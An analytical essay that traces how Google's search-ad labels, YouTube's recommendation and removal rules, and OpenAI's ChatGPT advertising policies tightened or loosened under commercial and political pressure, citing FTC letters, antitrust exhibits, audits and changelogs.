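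When the letters went out, Mary Engle, who ran the FTC's advertising division, explained in Search Engine Land's *FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines After "Decline In Compliance"* that the guidance was general and that the agency would have to prove deception in any particular case. She also said that, on pages where every result is paid, "a little tiny word 'ad'" would not be enough. In its letter to the specialised engines, the FTC promised to keep monitoring the area but did not set a date for a review or a minimum level of recognition for labels.

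In its 2002 letter, the agency asked for clearer disclosure in general terms and, by its own account, got it. In its 2013 letter, it described the design it wanted, and the largest search engine moved away from that design within a year. One possible reason for the difference is that advertising was worth far more by then, so a prominent label cost more in lost revenue, but two cases are too few to establish that.

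### How click tests can select fainter labels

A company can end up with less visible labels even if nobody there wants to deceive users. Suppose designers with no preference for faint labels produce twenty variants, ten slightly bolder than the current label and ten slightly fainter. Each bolder variant lowers clicks on advertisements by 1%, and each fainter one raises them by 1%. If the company launches whatever raises clicks, it will reject all ten bolder labels and launch the fainter ones. After ten launches, clicks are about 10% higher and the label is much harder to see.

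Test data would not show that a label was misleading people, because a click from someone who mistook an advertisement for an ordinary result looks the same as a click from an interested shopper. Edelman makes this argument about Google, adding that an A/B test counts extra clicks as an improvement, whereas the law requires a clear disclosure even if it reduces clicks. It is not publicly known whether Google chose its labels by counting clicks. Google said that it had tested the yellow box for months before the 2007 launch, but did not say what it measured.

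One site's figures suggest how much the end of shading in 2013–14 affected clicks. Gene McKenna, a product director at the discount site Groupon, reported that the site had been getting about 15% more clicks from unpaid results than from its paid ones. After the change, at one point it got 75% more from the paid ones. The ratio of paid to unpaid clicks had therefore roughly doubled. Edelman describes this as roughly double the paid clicks, but if the total stayed the same, paid clicks rose by about 37%.

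About three months later, most users had nearly gone back to their old habits. A test lasting a week or two would have recorded only the jump. The figures come from one well-known company, many of whose visitors were presumably searching for it by name, so they are a poor guide to the average advertiser.

Google researchers knew that short tests could mislead. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how they measured "ads blindness", the tendency of users to stop clicking on advertisements after bad experiences. They showed one group of browsers a changed page for months while another group saw the usual page, then showed both groups the same page. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what users had learned during the test.

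They also showed the changed page to a fresh group of browsers each day. By comparing this group with the long-exposed one on the same page and the same day, they could measure the learning as it happened instead of waiting until the end.

The results led Google to protect users more in at least one respect. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the company cut the number of advertisements on phones by about half over two years, because showing fewer was better for users and for business in the long run. This is good evidence against the idea that commercial testing always erodes safeguards, since a company that measures long-term effects may find that protecting users is good for business.

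The method protects labels less well. Hohnhold and colleagues left interface changes out of their predictive model because they were much harder to model. Their experiments could still measure a new label's long-term effect, but only on whether users kept clicking. A person who mistakes an advertisement for an ordinary result, finds what they wanted and clicks again next week counts as a success. To detect such mistakes, the company would need a guardrail metric that measures whether users recognize advertisements.

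### Revenue targets inside Google

Documents from *United States v. Google*, the government's antitrust case over search, partly show how revenue affected launches. In a January 2018 comment on an internal document released by the Department of Justice (2023), the commenter wrote that higher "RPM", or revenue per thousand queries, was generally seen as desirable for a launch, and that the approval process "somewhat reinforced" a drift in advertising prices. This is close to the selection effect described above, though it concerns prices and not labels. According to another comment beside it, prices would have changed even if Google had done nothing.

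*Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (The Star, 2023) reports that Google declared a "Code Yellow", an internal alarm, in February 2019 because it feared missing its search revenue target for the quarter. Google says it keeps its search and advertising teams apart. But Ben Gomes, then head of search, wrote in an email that the Department of Justice published that his team was "getting too close to the money", though he added that he could be persuaded either way.

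The exhibit most closely related to the labels is *Important SQV Update* (released in 2023), an email that Jerry Dischler, who worked on advertising, wrote on 3 May 2019. He warned that Google was likely to miss its revenue plan again. He said the search team was helping to speed up "a new mobile layout" that would be "very revenue positive", so that it could launch by the end of the month. Google introduced its black "Ad" label that same month, in a redesign of search on phones.

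Dischler's email shows that a quarterly target influenced how quickly Google wanted to launch a search layout. It is unclear whether Google made the label fainter to meet that target. Dischler doesn't mention labels, and only the date and the words "mobile layout" connect his email with the redesign. Even if he meant the same launch, the revenue could have come from some other part of it.

In the same exchange, Dischler and others considered whether to undo a recent change to the Chrome browser to bring back lost searches. Anil Sabharwal of the Chrome team argued against it, writing that everyone agreed undoing it would be worse for users, and offered other ways to increase searches. Dischler said he had not pushed harder because he did not want to "poison the culture" of any team.

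### The retreat of January 2020

In January 2020 Google brought the phone design to desktop computers. Unpaid results now had a small website icon at the top left, and advertisements had a black "Ad" in the same position. Users complained that Google was trying to trick them into clicking on advertisements, and marketing executives complained that they would have to pay for more clicks.

Google backed down almost immediately and began testing other arrangements on desktop, whereas Facebook took almost six months to partly reverse its December 2009 changes. Google's change was easy to see and to share in a screenshot, and the advertisers who objected were its customers.

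Google reversed only part of the change. It did not bring back the green outline or the shaded box, and it kept a black "Ad" label until 2022. It had introduced the same basic design on phones eight months earlier without a comparable backlash. Public reaction is therefore an unreliable measure of how much a safeguard has weakened, and a forecaster who took the quiet phone launch as proof that users didn't mind would have been surprised by the backlash in January.

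Google spokesman Josh Zeitz said the design was in line with the FTC's guidelines. *The New York Times*, as quoted in *More On The Ad Bubble* (2020), found that the design followed some but not others. The label was in the recommended position, but there was no prominent shading or border.

*More On The Ad Bubble* attributes the redesign to commercial pressure. The average price advertisers paid Google for each click had been falling for about a decade, by as much as 29% in a year, so the company needed more clicks to keep growing. The pressure was probably real, but it was present throughout the decade, so it can't explain why Google changed the label in one particular year. Google's income was also still growing, because clicks had increased faster than their price had fallen.

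### Google's standard and the 2025 redesign

In 2022 Google replaced "Ad" with a bold "Sponsored" on its own line. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads label is now a bold black text Sponsored label* quotes the company as saying that the new label "continues to meet our high standards for being distinguishable from search results". The position and bold type probably made the label easier to notice, but Google had dropped the word "Sponsored" in 2010, and some users had misunderstood it.

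Google's 2025 redesign went further by grouping text advertisements under one larger "Sponsored results" heading, which stays on the screen as people scroll, and letting people collapse the group with a click. Google kept the advertisements the same size and said it would still show no more than four in a group. The heading can also appear above or below AI Overviews, Google's generated summaries. The one possible loss is that the text advertisements in a group now share a single heading.

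The redesign is a counterexample to the idea that labels only get weaker. Google may even lose some clicks, since Adegbola, in *Google rolls out new global 'Sponsored results' ad label*, expects both the clearer heading and the hide button to affect how often people click. It is unclear whether the label is stronger than it was in 2002, because the heading is larger and stays in view but the coloured background has not returned.

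Google says the design upholds its "industry-leading standards for ad label prominence", but it gives no minimum size, contrast or recognition rate that an outsider could use to check that claim. Its published test results don't show how many people knew which links were advertisements. For the 2019 phone design, Google said that most users found websites easier to identify and that more than two-thirds found results quicker to scan. For the 2025 design, it said that people could navigate the top of the page more easily.

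## Limits on YouTube's recommendations

YouTube tightened its limits on recommendations over about a decade. Starting in 2023, it loosened many of its rules on what people may post. The two sets of rules are separate, so YouTube can allow a video on the site but decline to recommend it on the homepage or beside the video someone is watching.

| Date | Change | Kind of rule | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
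| 2011 | Racy and violent videos leave recommendations | Recommendation | Stronger |
| 2012 | Watch time replaces clicks as the main target | Recommendation | Mixed |
| 2015 | Sensational tabloid videos rank lower | Recommendation | Stronger |
| January 2019 | Fewer recommendations of "borderline" videos | Recommendation | Stronger |
| October–December 2020 | Bans on false claims about Covid vaccines and about fraud in past US presidential elections | Removal | Stronger |
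| June 2023 | End of the ban on false claims of past election fraud | Removal | Weaker |
| 2024 | End of the separate Covid rules; a general medical policy remains | Removal | Probably weaker |
| December 2024 | "Public interest" videos may break the rules for up to half their length | Removal | Weaker |
| 2025 | Ban on sending viewers to gambling sites | Removal | Stronger |
| October 2025 | Some banned creators may ask for a new channel | Penalty | Weaker |
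| December 2025 | Wider written exceptions in several policies | Removal | Weaker on paper |
| October 2026 | No recommendations for unoriginal Shorts, YouTube's short videos | Recommendation | Stronger, but for quality |

The table could be missing cases where a recommendation limit got weaker, because outsiders can't read a ranking system the way they can read a published removal rule.

### From clicks to watch time

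Until 2012, YouTube's suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. According to Business Insider, on 15 March that year the company changed the deciding factor to watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching. *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) explained that YouTube would count the time a viewer spent on later videos as well as on the suggested one. YouTube then applied the same measure to search results.

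Views immediately fell by 20% when YouTube began optimizing its recommendations for watch time, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). The company accepted that loss to make clickbait less rewarding, but it also had a commercial reason, since it told creators in 2012 that more watching meant more revenue. The change protected viewers from misleading thumbnails, which people usually click away from within seconds, but it may have exposed them to false stories that hold their attention. Someone absorbed by a false story about a school shooting, for example, may watch for an hour.

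YouTube set a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day and reached it in October 2016. The Daily Herald's *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant* (2019), a reprint of a Bloomberg News investigation, draws on interviews with more than twenty current and recent employees. They described managers who would not act on warnings about false and extreme videos because they feared it would reduce engagement.

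Yonatan Zunger, then a privacy engineer at Google, proposed that YouTube keep videos that nearly broke its rules but stop recommending them. The company rejected the proposal before he left in 2016. In early 2018, after a video claiming that survivors of a school shooting were actors appeared on the trending page, policy staff suggested that the page recommend only vetted news sources. Management rejected that too, according to a person who did not know the reason.

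YouTube denied that it put engagement above everything else, and said that since 2017 its recommendations had used a "responsibility" measure that included viewers' answers to satisfaction surveys. Most of Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and some had left the company in frustration. Zunger's account is stronger evidence because he gave his name and because YouTube adopted much the same idea in 2019. His account shows that the company had the safeguard available for more than two years before using it, but it doesn't show that engagement caused the delay.

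Managers did not always put engagement first. In October 2017 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected a plan to pay creators according to how long people watched them. Two people familiar with the exchange said he worried, among other things, that it would feed viewers more of what they already believed. Another said the plan was too complicated.

Limits on recommendations do not necessarily reduce watch time. When YouTube demoted tabloid videos, it found that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with setting no limits. Google similarly found that showing fewer advertisements on phones benefited the company in the long run.

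### Advertisers and the 2019 limit

By November 2017 advertisers were boycotting YouTube, and the company barred thousands of channels from earning ad money or from the site altogether. Bloomberg mentions the boycott but calls media coverage of disturbing videos aimed at children "the real catalyst", so advertisers were only one of several sources of pressure.

Advertisers had a lasting influence through the way YouTube makes money. YouTube's guidelines already kept ads off many borderline videos, and many advertisers opted out of the rest. The company argues that it loses a chance to earn revenue each time someone watches one of these videos. This is true if the viewer would otherwise have watched a video with ads. But if borderline videos keep people on the site who would have left, YouTube may still gain from them.

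Losing advertisers also does less to protect a safeguard when other advertisers replace them. *Conspiracy Brokers* (Ballard, 2022) compared advertisements on conspiracy channels with those on mainstream videos, using 184,218 appearances by 6,347 advertisers. Well-known brands advertised about as often on both, but advertisements that were likely predatory or deceptive were almost eleven times as common on the conspiracy videos.

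In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or contained misinformation that could cause harm. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false accounts of the 11 September 2001 attacks. The company expected the change to affect less than 1% of its videos. People could still find the affected videos through search, and a channel's subscribers could still see them among their recommendations. YouTube began with a small set of videos in the United States and had extended the limit to every market by March 2021.

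YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (2019) describes how the company used outside evaluators to identify borderline videos. Up to nine evaluators judged each sampled video using public guidelines, and doctors assessed videos about medical treatments. They considered whether a video was inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful. YouTube combined their answers into a score and trained a model to predict it for unrated videos. The recommendation system then demoted the videos that the model classified as borderline. YouTube could raise the score at which demotion starts without editing the public guidelines.

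By autumn 2019 YouTube had made more than 30 changes to the system. It reported that US watch time of borderline videos from recommendations to people not subscribed to the channel had fallen by 70%. It compared 28 days in September and October with the start of the policy in January. The figure did not include viewing by subscribers or by people who arrived through search or links on other sites.

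YouTube later set a goal that recommendations of borderline videos should produce less than 0.5% of all views. If borderline videos made up 0.5% of a billion hours of daily viewing, people would still watch five million hours of them every day.

*A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) is the closest outside check on the 2019 change. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, the researchers collected the 20 videos that YouTube suggested after the latest upload from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels. They kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos and used a text classifier to estimate how many promoted conspiracy theories. In a test, 78% of the videos the classifier flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of all the conspiratorial videos.

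The estimated share of conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and fell to 3% in early June 2019. Faddoul and colleagues also calculated a weighted share that counted recommendations on popular videos more heavily. The weighted share was lowest in May 2019, then rose steadily until it was only 40% below its level when YouTube announced the policy.

Faddoul and colleagues' 40% refers to recommendations of conspiracy videos, while YouTube's 70% refers to time spent on a wider class of borderline material. The researchers also used no viewing history, so they saw none of the personalised suggestions that most people get. Their starting point, late 2018, was a peak for conspiracy videos, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. Still, the rebound suggests that a safeguard can lose some of its effect within a year even if the company does not loosen it, perhaps because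 uploaders adapt.

### What audits of recommendations found

Researchers disagree about whether YouTube leads people towards extreme material, largely because they have asked different questions. Some use bots to follow its recommendations, while others record what real people watch.

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) combined simulated recommendations with commenters' histories. According to *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), about 5% of paths in those simulations led from moderate to extreme channels, compared with 16% in a rival study by Ledwich and Zaitsev. Yet *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) cites the rival study as evidence that YouTube favoured mainstream media. Both descriptions of that study can be right, since a system may send most viewers to mainstream channels and a minority to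 extreme ones.

Both early studies used bots with no viewing history. Haroon and colleagues instead trained 100,000 bots by having each one watch 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum, for 30 seconds per video. They then recorded each bot's homepage and followed a trail of "up next" suggestions. The recommendations matched each bot's assigned politics and became more radical along the trail, especially for bots trained on right-wing videos.

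To estimate a video's politics, the researchers looked at people who had shared it on Twitter and counted the prominent liberal accounts (*L*) and conservative accounts (*C*) that those people followed. The video's slant was

(*C* − *L*) / (*C* + *L*),

which runs from −1 for the most liberal audience to +1 for the most conservative. This measures who shares a video, not what is in it, so a mild video popular with conservatives would score as far right. Few real people watch 100 political videos in a row, either.

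Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, studied real viewing instead. From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record the videos they watched and the recommendations shown beside them. The researchers used experts' lists to identify extremist channels and "alternative" channels, which try to legitimise discredited views. They then defined falling down a "rabbit hole" using four conditions, applied one after another.

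| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme kind than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that kind | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The result looks tiny as a share of visits but larger as a share of people. If 3% of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users had the same experience, that would be 7.5 million people. Chen and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound and add that susceptible viewers may have been radicalised before 2019.

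They also found that people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of views of extremist channels' videos. The corresponding figure for alternative channels was 92.9%. These categories differ from YouTube's "borderline" class, but the pattern shows a gap in the 2019 limit, which did not apply to recommendations made to a channel's own subscribers. YouTube's 70% figure covers the people the policy was most likely to affect and leaves out much of the committed audience.

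Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report*, which describes another volunteer project, is less damning than it seems. Mozilla found that volunteers reported 3,362 videos they regretted watching between July 2020 and May 2021, and that 71% of the reports concerned videos YouTube had recommended. But YouTube has said that recommendations drive about 70% of all watch time. If so, regretted videos came from recommendations about as often as other videos did.

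Personalisation can still concentrate problematic videos among the people most open to them. Bisbee, Brown and colleagues followed 361 users in late 2020 and found that YouTube was more likely to recommend videos about the presidential election's legitimacy to those who doubted it.

Records of what people watch do not show what they would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to address this problem in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using viewing histories from October 2021 to December 2022. For each of 125 people, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then continued with the person's next 60 videos, while the other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations, each by a different rule.

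The researchers subtracted the partisanship of the recommended path from the partisanship of the person's own path. The difference was positive under all three rules, so people chose more partisan videos than YouTube offered them. It was largest for people who watched the most far-right material. When a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but they lasted longer on the homepage.

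This study has the best design of those reviewed here, but it probably makes YouTube look somewhat better than it should. Hosseinmardi and colleagues sorted people into far-right groups using all 120 videos, including the last 60, which they later compared with the recommendations. Choosing people partly for their partisan viewing in those 60 videos makes that viewing look more partisan. Each person's "own" path also includes videos that YouTube had recommended at the time. Only 17 of the 125 histories came from the heaviest far-right group.

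Newer work has not settled the dispute. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examines YouTube's news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign. It concludes that earlier viewing steered people towards politically similar videos, and that the ranking seemed to depend on engagement as well as the standing of news organisations. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* argues that platforms' incentives also affect how much extreme material people produce. An audit of recommendations would miss that effect because it examines only videos that already exist.

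YouTube's recommendations seem unlikely to have radicalised people on a large scale after 2019, although they do follow people's existing leanings. It is less clear how much the 2019 policy contributed to this, because neither Chen's group nor Hosseinmardi's made the same measurements before it. Their data also end in 2022, so they cannot show whether the limit held once YouTube began to loosen its removal rules.

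### Looser removal rules and wider exceptions

In June 2023 YouTube stopped removing false claims that widespread fraud had changed the results of past US presidential elections. It had banned such claims in December 2020 and removed tens of thousands of videos. YouTube's *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* (2023) argues that open debate matters even when people rely on disproven ideas. The company said removals could curtail political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm".

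If YouTube had evidence for that judgment, the change could count as a correction rather than erosion. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that a spokesperson, asked how YouTube had reached the conclusion, referred back to the statement. YouTube kept its bans on misleading people about how to vote. It also said it would keep favouring authoritative sources in election recommendations, so it had weakened a removal rule but announced no change to its limits on recommendations.

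YouTube made its next important change without announcing it. The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a reprint from *The New York Times*, describes training material for moderators that took effect on 18 December 2024. Previously, YouTube removed a video considered "in the public interest" if a quarter of it broke the rules. The new material raised that limit to half, or from 45 minutes to 90 in a three-hour podcast.

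The category covered debates about elections, race, gender, sexuality, abortion, immigration and other subjects. Moderators were to leave a video up when its value for free expression might outweigh the risk of harm, and to consult a superior if they were unsure. In one example from the training, YouTube had kept a video that falsely claimed Covid vaccines alter people's genes, because it discussed current news and did not explicitly advise against vaccination. The video later disappeared from the site for unknown reasons.

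YouTube eroded its safeguards by widening the exceptions to its rules. The written bans on hate speech and medical misinformation stayed the same but applied to fewer videos. YouTube had long made exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work, and before the 2024 election it added clips of candidates. Each addition could seem modest compared with the last, and someone who tracked only the main rules would have missed all of them.

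In September 2025 Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, told Congress in a letter that creators banned under the old Covid and election rules would have a chance to return. CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* (2025) quotes the company's promise of free expression "no matter the political atmosphere". In October YouTube began a trial, described in *Second chances on YouTube*, that let some banned creators request a new channel after a year. They would not get their subscribers back, and the trial excluded people banned for copyright infringement. YouTube said creators had asked for more ways to return and that many deserved a second chance. The trial changed the penalty for breaking a rule, since a lifetime ban could now end.

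In December 2025, YouTube widened the written exceptions in its policies on hate speech, misinformation, child safety and other subjects to cover public-interest material, such as campaign speeches and debates over government actions. Naidu (2025) recorded the edits in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Moderators had already worked under looser guidance for a year, so YouTube may have been disclosing existing practice in some of the new text, as Facebook did with its blunter policy of November 2009. A forecaster who dated the loosening from the public text would have placed it a year late.

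A looser removal rule also makes YouTube depend more on its recommendation limit. A video that YouTube would once have removed can now stay up, and the borderline classifier has to identify it before the system recommends it to viewers who don't follow the channel.

### Political and commercial pressure

Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, attributes the looser rules to commercial motives. He told *The New York Times* that such changes cut moderation costs and keep more engaging material online. YouTube has also become a leading distributor of podcasts, and long political discussions benefit most from the wider exceptions.

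The choice of subjects fits a political explanation better than a cost-saving one. A company mainly trying to save money on moderators would have reason to relax its rules on every subject. YouTube relaxed its rules on elections, Covid and political debate, subjects on which Republicans had attacked it, and tightened them on gambling. It also removed 192,586 hateful or abusive videos in the first quarter of 2025, 22% more than a year earlier, although more uploads could explain the increase.

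The timing also suggests that political pressure may have played a part. The guidance to moderators took effect six weeks after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, and Alphabet's letter answered subpoenas from a Republican-led committee. The March 2025 subpoena covered in Semafor's *House Republicans subpoena Google and YouTube parent* came too late to have caused the December guidance, but the committee's investigation had begun much earlier.

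Politicians also dispute why YouTube tightened its rules. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) alleges that YouTube and other companies changed their policies by the end of 2021 in response to the Biden administration's criticism. Alphabet's letter also said that officials had pressed the company to remove videos that broke no rules.

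In reply, Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, cited interviews with 20 Alphabet employees, none of whom described coercion. Some of those he quoted said only that they could not recall any. But YouTube adopted its rules on vaccine claims and election fraud in late 2020, before Joe Biden took office, so his administration cannot have caused YouTube to introduce them.

Raskin suspects that pressure from Trump prompted the letter. Within days of sending it, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account. Raskin asked the company for documents about any promises or threats, but the timing alone does not show that there were any. Political and commercial motives are hard to separate because a hostile government can cost a company money. YouTube's stated belief in free expression may be sincere, but it does not explain why the company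 did not publicize the December guidance.

Governments can also push towards stronger limits. In July 2026 Britain was considering rules to make the BBC and other public broadcasters easier to find on YouTube during major news events (Sood, 2026, *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm*). YouTube objected that this could reduce other creators' reach. A forecaster's record sheet should therefore include elections, subpoenas and lawsuits in the "pressure present" row, along with revenue targets and rivals' launches.

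## Advertising rules in AI assistants

ChatGPT's advertising rules are easier to trace than Facebook's defaults or Google's labels, because OpenAI published its promises before the first advertisement ran and has kept a numbered list of revisions since. OpenAI announced its plans on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). This was an open reversal, since less than two years earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising combined with AI "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", according to Deda's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (2026).

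### The promises of January and February 2026

OpenAI announced five principles. "Mission alignment", the claim that advertising supports the company's mission, is too vague to test, but the other four are more specific:

- Answer independence: advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are always separate and clearly labelled.
- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells users' data to them.
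- Choice and control: users can turn off personalisation and clear the data behind their advertisements. OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid advertisements, including a paid plan without any.
- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

The same announcement described some further limits as features of the coming test, not as principles. Advertisements would appear at the bottom of answers for logged-in American adults on the free plan or the $8-a-month Go plan. They would not appear in accounts that OpenAI knew or predicted belonged to under-18s, or near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Most of the later loosening affected these limits and did not change the wording of the principles.

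The test began on 9 February, when OpenAI published *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The post restated the January principles with small differences. It let free users opt out of advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages. Under "Long-term value", it no longer mentioned time spent or the priority of trust over revenue, and instead described how advertisements help people find products. OpenAI still referred readers to the January principles, so it had changed their emphasis without withdrawing them.

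Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI that week, warning that the company would have strong incentives to override its own rules in later versions of the advertising. In January, the University of Sydney's commentary *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) had raised much the same question of whether voluntary safeguards would hold once advertising became central to the business.

### Changes from March to November

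Most of the entries below come from the changelog at the end of the 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026). The others come from company announcements and press reports. The direction of each change is relative to the rule just before it.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What it affects | Direction | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | First published advertising policy | Everything | Starting point | Policy page |
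| April | No default block on advertisements in medical, legal and financial advice | Placement | Weaker | Changelog |
| During the pilot | Advertisements reach people who have not logged in | Audience | Weaker | Trade press |
| 30 April | Privacy policy covers purchase data from advertisers and sharing with marketing partners | Personal data | Weaker, or disclosure of existing practice | Revised policy |
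| May | New section on how OpenAI reviews advertisements | Enforcement | More specific | Changelog |
| July | New rules for advertisers; list of eligible health and finance categories | Who may advertise | Mixed | Changelog |
| 10 August | Ban on individual job and housing listings, but not on sites that carry them | Who may advertise | Unclear | Changelog |
| Later in August | Legal services allowed in the US | Who may advertise | Weaker | Changelog |
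| September | OpenAI may refuse advertisements that conflict with its principles, business interests or competitive position | Who may advertise | Neutral for users | Changelog |
| 16 September | Test of Sponsored Agents | Format | Unclear | Announcement |
| October | Test of visual advertisements during image generation | Placement | Probably weaker | Confirmed to the press |
| 20 November | More detail on placement and advertisers | Both | More specific | Changelog |

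By 20 November, OpenAI had not reversed any of the loosening. It describes its November revision as a clarification of existing policies, but the revision is hard to classify because added detail can either narrow or extend a rule. Ruling out an unannounced change would require comparing the new text with a saved copy of the September text.

### Who may advertise

OpenAI has separate rules on whether clinics may buy advertisements and whether those advertisements may appear beside conversations about illness. It loosened them at different times.

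The first advertisers mostly sold household goods, travel, local services, and digital products. By November, OpenAI also considered, case by case, American advertisers in several regulated fields. Those in health included insurers, hospitals, dentists, and companies selling medical tests. Those in finance included sellers of credit cards, mortgages, personal loans, and investment services. Most health and financial advertising was still not allowed outside the US.

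The rules on legal services changed fastest. In the 10 August version, which Southern examined, a summary line suggested that OpenAI might approve legal advertisers, but the detailed rule barred them. By the end of the month, OpenAI had reversed the detailed rule, and licensed American professionals could advertise services such as immigration and personal injury work. The November summary still refers to approval "on a limited basis", so anyone who compared only the summaries could have missed the change. In the changelog, OpenAI wrote that it made the August edit "to reflect" that legal services are permitted, so it may have accepted some of these advertisers earlier.

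OpenAI has said openly that it expects to allow more categories of advertisement as its safeguards and review systems mature, so none of this broke a promise, and a forecaster should expect the list to grow. It is harder to predict which exclusions will survive. OpenAI still refuses advertisements for political causes, gambling, alcohol, tobacco, dating apps, debt settlement and credit repair. It says many of these bans apply "currently", whereas illicit drugs are "never eligible".

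### Where advertisements may appear

The April revision is the clearest case of a weaker safeguard. OpenAI ended its default block on advertisements when people ask for medical, legal or financial advice, although it kept them out of "sensitive conversations". It called the change a "more precise approach".

That description has some merit. A block on everything medical would also cover users comparing electric toothbrushes, who lose little if they see an advertisement. But in January OpenAI had excluded health and other regulated topics without that qualification, and it cited no new safety finding for the change. In a 26 March update, it reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that people dismissed few advertisements, but it published no figures.

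OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want more conversations to be eligible for advertisements. AdExchanger reported that many advertisers struggled to spend their budgets during the pilot because ChatGPT showed too few advertisements. OpenAI cut the minimum spend from $200,000 to $50,000 and began showing advertisements to people who had not logged in. The April revision would have eased the shortage, though the shortage may not have been the reason for it.

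OpenAI's exclusion of minors from ads applies to accounts whose owners say they are under 18 or seem to be. Logged-out users can also see ads but have no account for OpenAI to check, so it is unclear how well the exclusion covers minors among them.

OpenAI's pages now give different versions of the health rule. The launch post still has the original wording, "health, mental health or politics", although OpenAI updated the post in March, May and August. The help page lists "personal health, mental health, or politics". The added word "personal" reflects most of the April change. OpenAI recorded the change in its changelog, but a user who had read only the launch post would expect no advertisements beside any medical question.

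The November policy has more detailed exclusions than the January announcement. OpenAI now rules out advertisements when a conversation involves:

- a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend
- significant mental distress
- unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT
- grief, loneliness, coercion or unstable housing
- urgent legal jeopardy or serious financial hardship
- political campaigning or persuasion

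Other exclusions cover gambling, weapons, disasters and armed conflict. Overall, OpenAI has moved from keeping ads away from certain topics to keeping them away from people in certain situations. The newer rule is narrower for general medical questions and probably broader for loneliness or debt, which the January text did not mention.

A rule about personal situations depends on what people reveal. When OpenAI decides whether a conversation is eligible for advertisements, it considers whether the user has disclosed a sensitive situation and whether the subject is central to the discussion. Suppose someone whose hand trembles asks about the early symptoms of Parkinson's disease without saying why. The January wording excluded advertisements there, but the November wording may allow them. OpenAI says its examples are not exhaustive, so its system might still exclude the conversation, but outsiders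 can't tell from the text.

The new advertisers will also put pressure on this rule. An immigration lawyer would presumably pay most to reach someone facing deportation, and a lender to reach someone who has run out of money. OpenAI excludes both kinds of conversation, the first as urgent legal jeopardy and the second as serious financial hardship. Automated systems make most of the decisions, so OpenAI could loosen the rule in practice by changing a threshold without changing the policy, just as YouTube could with its borderline score.

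OpenAI's October test changed when people see advertisements in ChatGPT. *OpenAI To Test Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (Osmundson, 2026) describes visual advertisements that appear in the US while users wait for ChatGPT to create an image. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the test. In January, OpenAI had planned to start with advertisements at the bottom of answers, where people could ignore them after reading what they came for. Advertisements shown during the wait are harder to ignore, though they may also be easier to tell apart from an answer.

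### Whether answers are affected

OpenAI has repeated its promise that ads will not influence its assistant's answers in almost every announcement about advertising, and has not weakened the wording. The public evidence is consistent with the promise but does not test it well.

SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking search results and advertisements, checked whether advertisers in ChatGPT also appeared in the answers above their advertisements. Deda reports that ChatGPT cited the advertiser's website in 3.63% of cases and mentioned the brand in 4.44%. These figures should be much higher if paying for an advertisement also bought a place in the answer. Advertising could still have a subtler influence, such as making ChatGPT describe the advertiser's type of product more warmly. To detect that, researchers would need to compare answers to the same questions with and without advertising.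 *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) discusses experiments in which a simple instruction led many models to recommend sponsored products. The risk is therefore real, though the experiments do not show that OpenAI gives such instructions.

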